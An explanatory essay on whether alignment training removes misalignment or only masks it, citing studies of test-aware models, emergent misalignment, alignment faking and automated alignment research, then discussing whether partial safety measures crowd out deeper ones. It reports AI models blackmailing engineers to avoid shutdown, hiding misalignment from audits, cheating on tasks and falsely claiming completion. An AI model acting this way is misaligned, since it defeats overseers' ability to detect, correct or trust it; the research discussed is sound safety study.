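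Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gives a version of the argument in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but he worries that the misalignment found so far is the easy kind. Models have written their bad intentions in their chains of thought and misbehaved openly, and researchers could provoke the misbehaviour with staged scenarios, so developers can check whether a fix has worked.

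He expects later models to hide misalignment better. Some models already try to hide it and do so badly, but models are getting better at recognising tests. He also argues, without experimental evidence, that training favours different characters as models become more capable. A language model can imitate many characters, including the scheming computers of science fiction and its own best guess at how a real superintelligence would act. A weak model plays the superintelligence too badly for training to reward it, but a stronger model plays it well. If that character is misaligned, it will be much harder to catch than a science-fiction villain.

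Hubinger worries most about misalignment arising from training on long tasks, such as running a business, which reward gathering resources and influence. A system that acquires long-term goals this way has a reason to behave well during training, because this keeps training from changing those goals. Its developers then see only good behaviour, and training no longer pushes its goals in any direction. In early 2024 he estimated a 20 to 25 percent chance that this would be a catastrophic problem. He says developers have done little of this kind of training so far, so the danger has hardly been tested.

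Every known case was easy to detect, but it is hard to know how much to infer from this, because harder cases that went undetected would not be among the known ones.

### How a real cure can make released models riskier

Training can reduce misalignment and still make the released models more dangerous. In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 candidate models, of which 20 percent are misaligned. A test catches 90 percent of the misaligned models and never rejects an aligned one. Training all the candidates cures half of the misaligned models but makes the rest harder to detect, so the same test catches only 10 percent of them.

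| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models | 200 | 100 |
| Misaligned models the test catches | 180 | 10 |
| Misaligned models that pass | 20 | 90 |
| Aligned models that pass | 800 | 900 |
| Misaligned share of models that pass | 2.4% | 9.1% |

The training halves the number of misaligned models, but a model that passes the test is now almost four times as likely to be misaligned as one that passed before the training.

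The training would have made passing models safer if the test had still caught more than 77.5 percent of misaligned models. At exactly that rate, 22.5 misaligned models would pass alongside the 900 aligned ones, the same proportion as before the training. Training that fixes half of the misaligned models can therefore make passing models safer even if the remaining ones become slightly harder to catch, but not if they become much harder to catch.

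The damage comes entirely from relying on the test after training. If the developer would have released its models regardless of the test results, the training cuts the misaligned share from 20 percent to 10 percent. The order of the steps also matters. Suppose the developer tests first, discards the 180 models that fail and trains the other 820. If the training cures half of the 20 misaligned models among them, only 1.2 percent of the released models are misaligned. Developers rarely have spare models to discard, but they can keep the test results from before the training and give them more weight than later results.

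The example also treats all misaligned models as equally harmful. If a masked model misbehaves a tenth as often as an openly misaligned one, 90 masked models do less everyday harm than 20 openly misaligned ones. This reduction matters little if the remaining misbehaviour is concentrated in situations where a model could do a great deal of damage. A developer that believes it has removed misalignment when it has only masked it will also overestimate how safe its systems are, which in Trammell's model leads it to build more capable ones.

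### Repeated correction and the "bumpers" proposal

The main reply to the masking argument is that developers correct a model repeatedly, rather than trusting it after one correction, and each correction can bring it closer to good aims. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes this approach for the first systems with roughly the abilities of a human expert, and compares it to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter.

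The developer trains a model and audits its behaviour and internal workings at several points, using methods that are as independent of one another as possible. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, for example by reading training logs or comparing earlier versions of the model. The developer then returns to a version from before the problem arose, changes whatever seems responsible and resumes training. Monitoring continues after release and can restart the process.

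Rewinding is the part of the plan that addresses masking most directly. Anthropic wants each response to treat the cause of the misalignment, not just hide its first symptoms. If a badly designed task has taught a model to cheat, the developer removes the task and retrains, rather than keeping that model and training it to stop cheating where people can see.

The proposal is a bet that the process will stop producing warning signs after a fairly small number of attempts, and that a model which reaches that point is very likely to be aligned. The supporting evidence is a lack of naturally occurring cases of misalignment that thorough testing could not have caught. This evidence has the same weakness as Hubinger's observation, although wide public use gives hidden faults some chance of being discovered.

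Anthropic acknowledges that each repetition of the process selects slightly for models that can get past the audits. A developer might be able to repeat it thousands of times with excellent versions of all the methods Anthropic proposes, but even a handful of repetitions could be too many with only two or three methods and some bad luck.

Failed attempts are a bad sign even if no model learns to evade audits. Suppose a developer thinks its training method is equally likely to produce misaligned models 20 percent or 60 percent of the time, and its audits catch 90 percent of misaligned models. If the first model passes, it has about a 6 percent chance of being misaligned. If three models fail and the fourth passes the same audits, that chance is about 12 percent, because the failures make the 60 percent rate more likely. The developer can lower this risk only by using what it learned from the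 failures to improve the method.

Anthropic also states an upper limit to the plan. Once systems are much better than people at reasoning about safety, it expects them to be harder to align with existing methods and more likely to get past audits in ways no human tester would think of. By then, it hopes to have trustworthy AI systems researching the problem.

### Training that fits the test too closely

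Probably the clearest published example of partial masking in real products comes from Anthropic. Its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to fix this.

They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test, in which an AI system could have reached its goal unethically but did not. The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22 percent to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI system's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1 percent.

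Despite this apparent success, the training did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it weakens a developer's ability to detect misalignment while doing little to reduce misalignment in general. In the worked example, it would lower the test's catch rate and cure few models.

Two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained this way. Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail on the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

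Training worked better with a different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the AI system for advice. These examples were quite unlike the test, because the system faced no dilemma itself and had no chance to act. Yet they cut misbehaviour on the test to about 1 percent with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also did best on the broader audit. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Misbehaviour was 19 percent when the researchers skipped a last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's written principles.

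The masking argument does not easily explain this second result, because a model that had only learned to avoid blackmail in staged scenarios would gain nothing from advising people on their own dilemmas. However, the researchers say their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

### Faults that return with a reminder

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested masking more directly by giving models a known fault and then applying common fixes. The fault was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour misbehaves much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also give dangerous medical advice.

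One common fix is to dilute the bad training data with good data. In one experiment, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer to ordinary questions unrelated to the sea. When the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned.

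Training on insecure code had a larger effect. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions. When the instructions asked for answers in a format resembling the code, the rate was 25 percent. A developer that tested the model only on the ordinary questions would have found almost no misalignment.

Another fix is to train on good data after the bad data. After 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation, misaligned answers were close to zero on ordinary questions and 0.41 percent with the code-like format. The training still hid some misalignment, but it removed most of it. The two runs used different amounts of good data, so they do not show which fix is better in general. They do show that two models can look equally well behaved on an ordinary test even when one retains more than 50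 times as much misbehaviour as the other.

The researchers also studied inoculation prompting. This technique adds an instruction during training that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable or requested, so that the model does not take it as a sign of its general character. It prevented misbehaviour in normal use, but similar instructions could bring the misbehaviour back. In one experiment, even instructions with the opposite meaning did so. Misbehaviour returned less when the model had written its own training examples or when the examples included reasoning. In one test with DeepSeek-V3.1, adding reasoning was associated with a drop in misbehaviour from 18.4 percent to 3.1 percent.

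These were small experiments with faults that the researchers had planted, and they did not use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that commercial models go through. But Dubiński and colleagues cite a more realistic Anthropic study of models that became misaligned after learning to cheat on their training tasks. Training on human ratings removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. Inoculation prompting did better, reducing misalignment by 75 to 90 percent.

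A fix can also reduce one fault while strengthening another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines training that rewards a model for behaving the same way when a request is reworded. This training suppressed some brittle faults, such as cheating on tasks, but amplified sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which was already stable across different wordings. The paper recommends dealing with sycophancy before consistency training and checking for faults again afterwards.

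Language can have a similar effect to format. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, ran 1,584 simulations of AI agents talking in groups, varying how many had safety instructions. Giving more agents these instructions reduced harmful group behaviour by 1.8 standard deviations in English but increased it by about 0.8 in Japanese. Across 16 languages, the instructions helped in eight and had no effect or did harm in the other eight.

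This is weaker evidence about masking than the training experiments provide. The instructions were part of the prompt and did not change the models, Fukui devised the composite index used to measure harm, and the Japanese reversal did not appear in every model family. The narrower practical lesson is that a safety measure that works in English needs testing in other languages.

### Teaching models that AI systems behave well

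Developers can also try to shape a model's aims before any fault appears. Models learn about AI systems from the internet, where many stories and articles describe AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model might come to expect that it will behave the same way.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch to test this. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. One version was trained on ordinary web text. For another, about 1 percent of the training text was artificial documents in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice and behaved well. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option.

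The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model with the extra documents. Those documents covered the same scenarios as the questions, so the model might have learned little more than the answers, but the rate also fell from 40 percent to 6 percent on questions for which the researchers had written no documents. Filtering out most discussion of AI helped less, leaving rates of 31 and 22 percent on the two sets of questions.

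The benefit also lasted through later training. All the models went through the same safety and chat training. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model with the extra documents.

OpenAI then tried a version of this on a more capable model, with much less encouraging results. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three copies of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and the third on neither set. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training that might have hidden the documents' effect.

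On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On all but two of the chat tests, the copy that had read about good AI systems did about as well as the copy that had read about bad ones. It did better on one of those two and worse on the other. On tests where the model worked as an agent, the three copies had nearly the same average score.

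This is a failure to generalise, not quite a mask, because the documents did not hide any misbehaviour. But a developer that used only the multiple-choice questions would have made the same mistake as with a mask. OpenAI describes the work as preliminary. It tested one set of documents, which may have been too small, at one stage of training. Kutasov and colleagues got better results by combining documents about Claude's principles with stories about admirable AI systems, which reduced blackmail on their test from 65 percent to 19 percent. Neither the documents nor the stories were about blackmail. In related experiments with a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

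### Evidence that fixes can generalise

The best evidence against the masking argument comes from alignment research done by AI systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and making things up. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and shared their results.

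The scoring made it hard to succeed by fixing one test. Each fault had three to five tests built from different sources. For each test, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

They then combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that achieved half of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 33 percent. They also rejected methods that clearly made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

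For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw. The researchers then tested methods that had done well using Petri, an automated audit in which another AI system tries to provoke misbehaviour over several turns. The trained models did better for almost every fault and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

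Chen and colleagues also found that training against a single test did not generalise. Together with Anthropic's blackmail experiments, this suggests that masking depends heavily on how narrow the training is, which developers can partly control.

The agents' methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison was uneven because the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. A monitor flagged 2.4 percent of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating, mostly for rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the reported results came from these flagged methods.

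Another experiment is closer to commercial practice but provides less evidence about masking. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The early version reached an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the finished product. The researchers used Petri both to guide the search and to measure the result, so it was no longer an independent check. However, they rejected any method that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested.

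All of this concerns faults that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that an automated researcher cannot fix a fault that has no test, and they did not check whether the gains would survive long training on other tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research has no clear test of success. Even automated researchers that are not trying to sabotage the research could produce convincing work with errors nobody notices, which would leave developers confident in a model they had failed to align.

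In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike reports evidence from commercial models. On Anthropic's automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better aligned than the models the company had released four months earlier, and Opus 4.5 was better still. He considers whether the models were only getting better at recognising audits. While developing Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that made the model much more aware of being tested. The final model was much less aware of being tested and also much less misaligned.

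If good scores had come mainly from recognising tests, one would expect misbehaviour to rise as that ability fell. Leike concludes that test awareness has some effect but explains little of the progress. This is only one case, and he does not say how much else changed in the model at the same time. But it is the right kind of evidence, because test awareness, which could be producing a false result, varied.

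### Misbehaviour that is still visible

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had a very different impression of the same model. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he describes using Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, for long, difficult projects. He reports that they often stopped early and claimed to have finished, played down problems, and skipped the parts of a task that were hardest to check. On very hard tasks, they quite often cheated without saying so. He would consider a human colleague who behaved this way "pathologically dishonest".

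Greenblatt suspects that training on tasks that are hard to grade has rewarded the models for seeming to succeed. He does not think they have a secret plan. He acknowledges that his projects are unusual and make these faults more common, and that some of the faults are hard to tell apart from lack of ability.

His account weakens the idea that developers have already trained away every visible fault and left only hidden ones, because anyone who gives these models a hard enough task can see the problem. But he also found them much less aligned than Anthropic's published assessments had led him to expect. That gap could mean that training had masked the faults. A simpler explanation is that the assessments contained few tasks like his. If so, nobody had trained these faults out of sight, because few people had looked for them.

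The risk that training hides misalignment may grow as developers fix the bad behaviour Greenblatt describes, because they prefer training methods that produce better behaviour in everyday use. This preference can favour a model that still games its training but shows no sign of it in its work. A model that schemes to gain power later would fit this description, since it has good reason to do well in training and look trustworthy everywhere else. Greenblatt notes that other kinds of model would fit too.

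He thought these faults had about a 70 percent chance of being greatly reduced within a year, on tasks equally hard for the models of the time, and a 45 percent chance of almost disappearing. He thought similar faults would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what a good answer is. If he is right, the visible evidence will fade first in everyday work and last in areas such as alignment research, where checking is hardest.

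OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face showed that more serious misbehaviour has also remained visible. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It said that recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

### How to tell a cure from a mask

The simplest check is whether an improvement shrinks as the tests become less like the training. The improvement should hold up in new settings if training removed the misalignment, and fail in some of them if training only hid it. OpenAI's documents about good AI systems had an effect on multiple-choice questions that didn't carry over to agent tasks, whereas Anthropic's advice examples improved behaviour in situations quite unlike them. A developer can run this check only with tests it has kept out of training.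 It must also avoid using those tests too often to choose between models, or they will gradually lose their value, as the bumpers proposal describes.

Distance alone is not enough, because the faults that Dubiński and colleagues planted came back when the questions resembled the bad training data. Ordinary questions, which were further from that data, revealed almost nothing. Developers therefore also need to test with questions close to any training data that may have taught the model something bad. They can do this better than outside auditors, who usually cannot see the training data, though even developers may not know which of their data was harmful.

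A third approach is to change how easily a model can recognise a test. If misbehaviour stays low when the model is less aware of being tested, as Leike reports for Opus 4.5, that is evidence that training removed the misalignment. If misbehaviour rises, training at least partly hid it. Monitoring and data screening can add evidence, but researchers have found that both can miss misalignment.

Experiments with planted faults come closest to measuring the catch rate in the worked example. Researchers can build models with a known kind of misalignment, apply a fix and count how many of the models that remain misaligned now pass the test. Hubinger favours this approach because researchers know the right answer in advance, and he wants to use it to study long-task training before the problem appears in commercial models. It is unclear whether planted faults respond to fixes in the same way as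 natural ones. A fault planted with a few thousand examples may be much easier to remove, or to hide, than one that developed over months of training.

Looking inside a model could help when its behaviour doesn't show whether it is aligned. Hubinger argues that a more capable model will be better at acting aligned during a test, but not clearly better at doing so without thinking about the test. If researchers could read those thoughts reliably, they could distinguish an aligned model from a misaligned one that behaves identically.

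Most of these checks need someone who can recognise bad behaviour. Leike expects this to fail for systems whose actions people no longer understand, and he calls aligning such systems an unsolved problem. His plan is to first build an AI researcher about as good as today's human alignment researchers, so that people could still read and judge its work. It would then work on aligning the more capable systems. For this plan to succeed, the fixes developers apply to the AI researcher have to remove its misalignment rather than just hide it.

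## Whether partial measures draw effort and support away from deeper ones

Partial mitigations could delay a fundamental solution by taking up researchers' time, even if they don't make anyone reckless or hide any faults. Researchers who develop a training method that removes misalignment, for example, might otherwise have looked for a way to align systems that nobody can check.

Crowding out occurs when a partial measure draws money, attention or political support away from a deeper one. It is easy to confuse with risk compensation. Suppose a government makes seat belts compulsory. Risk compensation occurs if drivers speed because they feel safer, while crowding out occurs if the government drops a plan for safer roads because belts seem to have dealt with the problem. A researcher who studied only how people drove would not detect the crowding out.

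Partial measures compete most directly with deeper ones for researchers and money, since a person who spends a year building a monitor cannot spend that year on theory. Public attention is also limited, but it can shift within days and nobody allocates it. Voters can support both kinds of measure at once, so a partial measure can reduce political support for a deeper one only by changing what people think, for example by persuading them that the problem is already under control.

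### What the argument assumes

In its simplest form, the argument has three premises:

1. The resource is fixed, so more for one measure means less for others.
2. The people who control the resource see the two measures as substitutes.
3. The deeper measure would otherwise have received the resource.

The supply of effort and support may not be fixed. If a monitor catches something alarming, the company could respond by hiring more safety researchers of every kind. Partial and deeper measures may also complement each other, as syringe exchange and methadone treatment seem to have done in Seattle. And the deeper measure might not have received the resources anyway. If a company would otherwise have assigned its engineers to make models more capable, asking them to build safeguards takes nothing away from alignment theory. Likewise, a weak law can displace a strong one only if the strong one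 had some chance of passing.

A partial measure can be worth adopting even if it crowds out a deeper one to some extent. Let b be the benefit of the partial measure, B the benefit of the deeper one, and x the amount by which the partial measure lowers the deeper one's chance. If the benefits add up, the partial measure is worthwhile when b is greater than xB. For example, if the deeper measure would do 20 times as much good, the partial one is worthwhile as long as it lowers the deeper one's chance by less than 5 percentage points.

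### A carbon tax and an easier alternative

Some of the clearest experiments on this question concern climate policy. A nudge steers people towards a choice without forbidding the others, for instance by enrolling households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opt out. A carbon tax would cut emissions much more, but it costs people money. Some critics worried that nudges would weaken support for such taxes. The economist Richard Thaler, who helped to popularise nudges, pointed out in 2017 that the only source cited for this view was a newspaper opinion piece. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein write in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that this lack of evidence led them to run six experiments, which they published in 2019.

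Participants imagined they were policymakers. In three experiments, some could adopt only a tax of $40 per ton of carbon, while others could adopt the tax, the renewable electricity nudge, both or neither. In the other three, the researchers mainly varied which policy people decided on first. The table gives the share who supported the tax, whether or not they also chose the nudge.

| Comparison | Participants | Tax alone or first | Nudge available or first |
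|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the test | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat that stressed the tax's costs | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Green energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Retirement savings nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Order of decisions, online participants | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Order of decisions, public policy graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% |

People backed the tax less only when the nudge dealt with the same problem. The retirement savings nudge had no effect on support for the tax, so a general reluctance to adopt two policies at once does not explain the drop. Deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge. The two replications were not statistically significant on their own, but the average effect across all the climate experiments was about 0.3 standard deviations, which is modest but fairly consistent.

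Participants generally rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax. In the last experiment, 60 percent supported the tax after deciding on the nudge. When the researchers told participants that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, support for the tax rose to 72 percent, about the same as when people considered the tax first. It rose to 73 percent when they explained instead that the tax revenue could lower other taxes. Neither message noticeably reduced support for the nudge.

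The second of these results is weaker evidence about crowding out, because a promise of lower taxes would probably make a carbon tax more popular whether or not anyone mentioned a nudge. The result of telling people about the nudge's small effect is more informative, because it suggests that people can support a partial measure without losing interest in a deeper one if they know how little the partial one does.

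Participants made hypothetical choices that had no consequences for them. A 15-point fall in support is also weak evidence of how much less likely a tax is to become law, since legislators respond to parties and lobbyists as well as to public opinion.

### Individual remedies and systemic ones

Loewenstein later took the argument much further with the behavioural scientist Nick Chater. Both had spent years designing ways to help individuals save more, eat better or use less energy. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) concluded that this had been a mistake. They argue that such individual remedies do little themselves and draw support away from systemic ones such as taxes, regulations and new institutions.

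Good evidence supports the claim that individual remedies have little effect. Chater and Loewenstein cite an analysis of all 126 trials by two large US nudge units, covering 23 million people. The average effect was 1.4 percent, compared with 8.7 percent for nudges reported in academic journals, and selective publication explained most of the gap.

Environmental research offers mixed evidence that partial measures reduce support for deeper ones. In Japan, Werfel asked a randomly chosen group of households to report what they had done to save energy. Those households were then less supportive of a carbon tax, apparently because they had come to see individual action as more important relative to government regulation. But a meta-analysis by Maki and colleagues found that environmentally friendly behaviour reduced support for policy only slightly. It also slightly strengthened people's intentions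 to take further action, even if they did not follow through.

Chater and Loewenstein say that small measures can also draw other resources away from larger ones. Officials have limited time, so even a policy with a high benefit-to-cost ratio can be a mistake if it distracts them from something larger. Researchers also have limited time and funding. And if policymakers come to expect randomised trials, they will tend to favour the small changes that are easy to test. A government can randomly send different letters to thousands of taxpayers and count who pays, but it usually cannot randomly assign half of them to a different tax system.

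Several researchers published replies. Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, write that far more of them supported the central idea than rejected it. Thaler, Cass Sunstein and Michael Hallsworth were among those who thought the concern was misplaced or overstated. Hertwig (2023), in *The real cause of our complicity*, accepts that the field has drawn support away from systemic reform but blames the field's preoccupation with human irrationality. Chater and Loewenstein answer that irrationality could just as well justify stricter regulation, as it does for children and alcohol.

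Johnson and Dana object that a bad nudge wastes money, whereas a bad regulation can do much wider damage. Chater and Loewenstein agree that reformers should be careful, but think the worst regulations are those that powerful industries write for themselves.

Chater and Loewenstein also argue that many problems persist because someone profits from them, not because nobody knows what to do. Governments knew that taxes and bans would reduce smoking, but tobacco companies fought those measures for decades. Sunstein called this kind of explanation a conspiracy theory. Chater and Loewenstein reply that companies can each pursue their own interests without any secret plan.

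AI companies also have reasons to prefer safeguards that let them keep growing. But the smoking comparison fits a legal limit on training, which governments could adopt now if they had enough support, better than it fits a fundamental solution to alignment, which nobody knows how to build. Losing researchers would set back work on that solution more directly than losing votes would.

### Solar geoengineering and emissions cuts

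Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space. It would leave the greenhouse gases in the air, much as a safeguard around a misaligned model leaves the model misaligned. Many people fear that even talking about geoengineering will weaken support for cutting emissions.

Experiments have mostly failed to confirm that partial measures draw effort and support away from deeper ones. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a Facebook experiment with about 340,000 people. Messages about solar geoengineering or removing carbon dioxide from the air mostly did not change support for a large US environmental charity, compared with ordinary climate messages. The exceptions involved extreme messengers and framings.

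In some laboratory games, the opposite of crowding out happened. Players decided how much to invest in preventing a loss that would hit the whole group, and on average they invested more when they could also deploy a risky technology modelled on geoengineering. The prospect of somebody using it seems to have made them cooperate.

Geoengineering sounds frightening, while a nudge such as enrolling people in a green electricity plan sounds easy and harmless, which may be why their effects differ. A partial measure that looks like a painless answer could reduce demand for a deeper one, while one that looks desperate could increase it. This is a guess based on comparing separate experiments. If it is right, a company that advertises its misuse filters as making AI safe is more likely to weaken support for regulation than one that describes them as a stopgap.

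The experiments measured how members of the public and players in games responded, and governments or companies may respond differently. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, a policy brief based largely on work by Gernot Wagner and Christine Merk, calls crowding out "clearly real" and predicts that vested interests will use geoengineering as another excuse for inaction, but concludes that this is no reason to avoid the research. SRM360's *Facts and Myths* notes that even in hindsight, it would be hard to tell whether geoengineering had slowed emissions cuts, because there is no world without it for comparison. For the same reason, it has been impossible to know whether efforts to adapt to climate change have reduced efforts to prevent it.

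People also disagree about which delays count as harmful. If geoengineering reduced the damage from each ton of emissions, someone weighing costs against benefits might reasonably choose to cut emissions more slowly. But that choice could suit people alive now and leave their descendants dependent on continued geoengineering. A society that relied on monitoring to run misaligned systems might similarly leave later generations dependent on that monitoring.

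### Competition between plans for AI

One dispute among people worried about AI risk is partly about political support. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes two broad plans. One is to win a global pause, ideally lasting decades, and use the time to research alignment or make the pause permanent. The other, if no pause can be agreed, is for the more safety-minded companies to build up a lead over their rivals, stop when their systems are close to superintelligence, and spend the months of their lead on alignment research.

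Some campaigners see preparing the fallback as a distraction from winning a pause. Alexander thinks this view has gone too far. He would pursue the pause as hard as possible and still prepare the fallback. He worries that people are giving up a real chance of carrying out the fallback competently for at most a tiny increase in the chance of a pause. His concern is that the more ambitious plan is crowding out the less ambitious one, rather than the reverse.

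The plans mostly need different things. A pause needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology for checking that countries comply. The fallback needs good alignment teams inside leading companies. The plans compete most directly for those companies' current employees, because some campaigners say these employees have a duty to quit, and a researcher who resigns in protest cannot lead one of those teams during the last months before superintelligence.

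How much this matters depends on how long a solution would take. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks learning to align superintelligence with high confidence will take more than a year or two, even with AI systems speeding up the research. He favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. If he is right, a lead of a few months would not be enough, and any support the fallback took from a pause would be a serious loss. But neither he nor Alexander offers evidence on how often people who support company safety work become less willing to support a pause. An experiment like the one on the carbon tax could test this.

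### How many people work on AI safety

AI safety is a small field. By one estimate, it had about 1,250 researchers worldwide in 2025, while frontier AI companies employed more than 17,000 people. Safety papers made up 3.3 percent of AI publications in 2023. Global funding for AI safety was less than 1 percent of what frontier companies raised from investors each year.

These figures combine many kinds of work, including misuse filters and tests of current products. Research aimed more directly at a fundamental solution is done on a far smaller scale. Recent estimates for five programmes outside the main companies are as follows.

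| Programme | What it aims for | Researchers | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA, UK) | Mathematical tools for verifying AI systems | About 50 | £59 million in total |
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | A system that makes predictions but cannot act, used to check other systems | About 15 | $30 million raised |
| Assistance games (mainly CHAI, Berkeley) | Systems that learn what people want while remaining unsure of it | 8–12 | About $1 million a year |
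| Heuristic explanations (ARC) | Mathematical explanations of how a model works, used to estimate its risk | 6–10 | $500,000 a year |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (CORAL) | Mathematics for controlling what a system comes to value | 2–3 full-time | $100,000 a year |

Together, these programmes have 81 to 90 researchers, equal to about 7 percent of the estimated 1,250 people working on safety. That share is rough because it leaves out people inside companies who work on fundamental questions, and some of the mathematicians and engineers in the table may not be among the 1,250. It is also debatable which work counts as fundamental, especially in interpretability.

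Theorists can become a smaller share of a field even as their number grows, so a small share does not show that practical work has displaced theory. If a field grew from 100 researchers to 1,000 and its theorists doubled from 40 to 80, their share would still fall from 40 percent to 8 percent. Practical work might have drawn people who would otherwise have become theorists, or people who would never have joined the field. Telling these apart would require following individual researchers and grants over time, or finding a place where funding for practical work rose suddenly for an unrelated reason.

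Counting the projects that switch from fundamental to practical work could easily mislead about whether one displaces the other, as Safeguarded AI shows. The programme first aimed to build a prototype "guardian" AI that would mathematically check another system's actions before allowing them. In November 2025 it abandoned the prototype and turned to verification tools that frontier companies could use. It changed course because AI capabilities had advanced faster than expected, leaving less time for the work, not because somebody's safeguard had succeeded.

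The counts are more useful for judging whether the supply of researchers is fixed. One percent of the frontier companies' staff would be about 170 people, roughly twice as many as in the five programmes. Fundamental research seems to lose far more potential researchers to capability work than it could lose to safeguards. New money can also arrive quickly. The organisation Resolution started in 2026 with $160 million, more than any programme in the table, mainly to work on overseeing stronger systems and automating alignment research.

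### Whether practical work starves theory

Even so, researchers who have already chosen safety may move towards practical problems. A company gains from a model that refuses dangerous requests or stops cheating on coding tasks, and it can measure the improvement within weeks. A theory of alignment for superintelligence might produce nothing usable for years, and researchers may not be able to tell whether it is right. Those who need jobs, publications or promotion have good reason to choose practical problems.

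Chater and Loewenstein's point about standards of evidence implies that a field that judges work by its test scores will favour work on faults that have tests. Automated research could strengthen this tendency, because AI agents like those of Chen and colleagues can fix only those faults.

Cheap automated labour could instead free people to work on problems that still need human judgement, but that depends on whether it saves them time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six times as many hours as employees. Output per person rose, but human attention became the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and employees spent increasing amounts of time building tools to keep track of the agents.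 If alignment researchers have the same experience, AI will add a great deal of labour to their field without adding much of the judgement that theory requires.

Defenders of practical work reply that it gives theorists something to study. Researchers could only speculate about how misalignment would appear until they had capable models. They can now study actual misbehaviour, such as Claude's blackmail in fictional scenarios, and a theory of alignment would have to explain why some fixes generalised better than others.

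The other reply is that practical work brings people into the field. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. This is plausible, but recruits who admire a company's safeguards may spend years making its models more capable rather than working on safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that candidates who want to seem a good cultural fit may mention a practice that had little to do with their choice, which would lead rival companies to overestimate how much it helps with recruiting.

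Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice, but he thinks it is a mistake to expect the same careful operation to be enough for superintelligence. On this view, practical safety work could be well worth funding and still leave too few people working on the main problem. Its success might even make that shortage harder to notice.

### Safetywashing

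Some of the effort that companies count as safety work might not improve safety. Ren and co-authors examined this concern in *Safetywashing* (2024) by comparing many language models' scores on safety benchmarks with the models' general capability. On many of the benchmarks, more capable models scored higher. A company could therefore present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety by reporting the stronger model's higher score.

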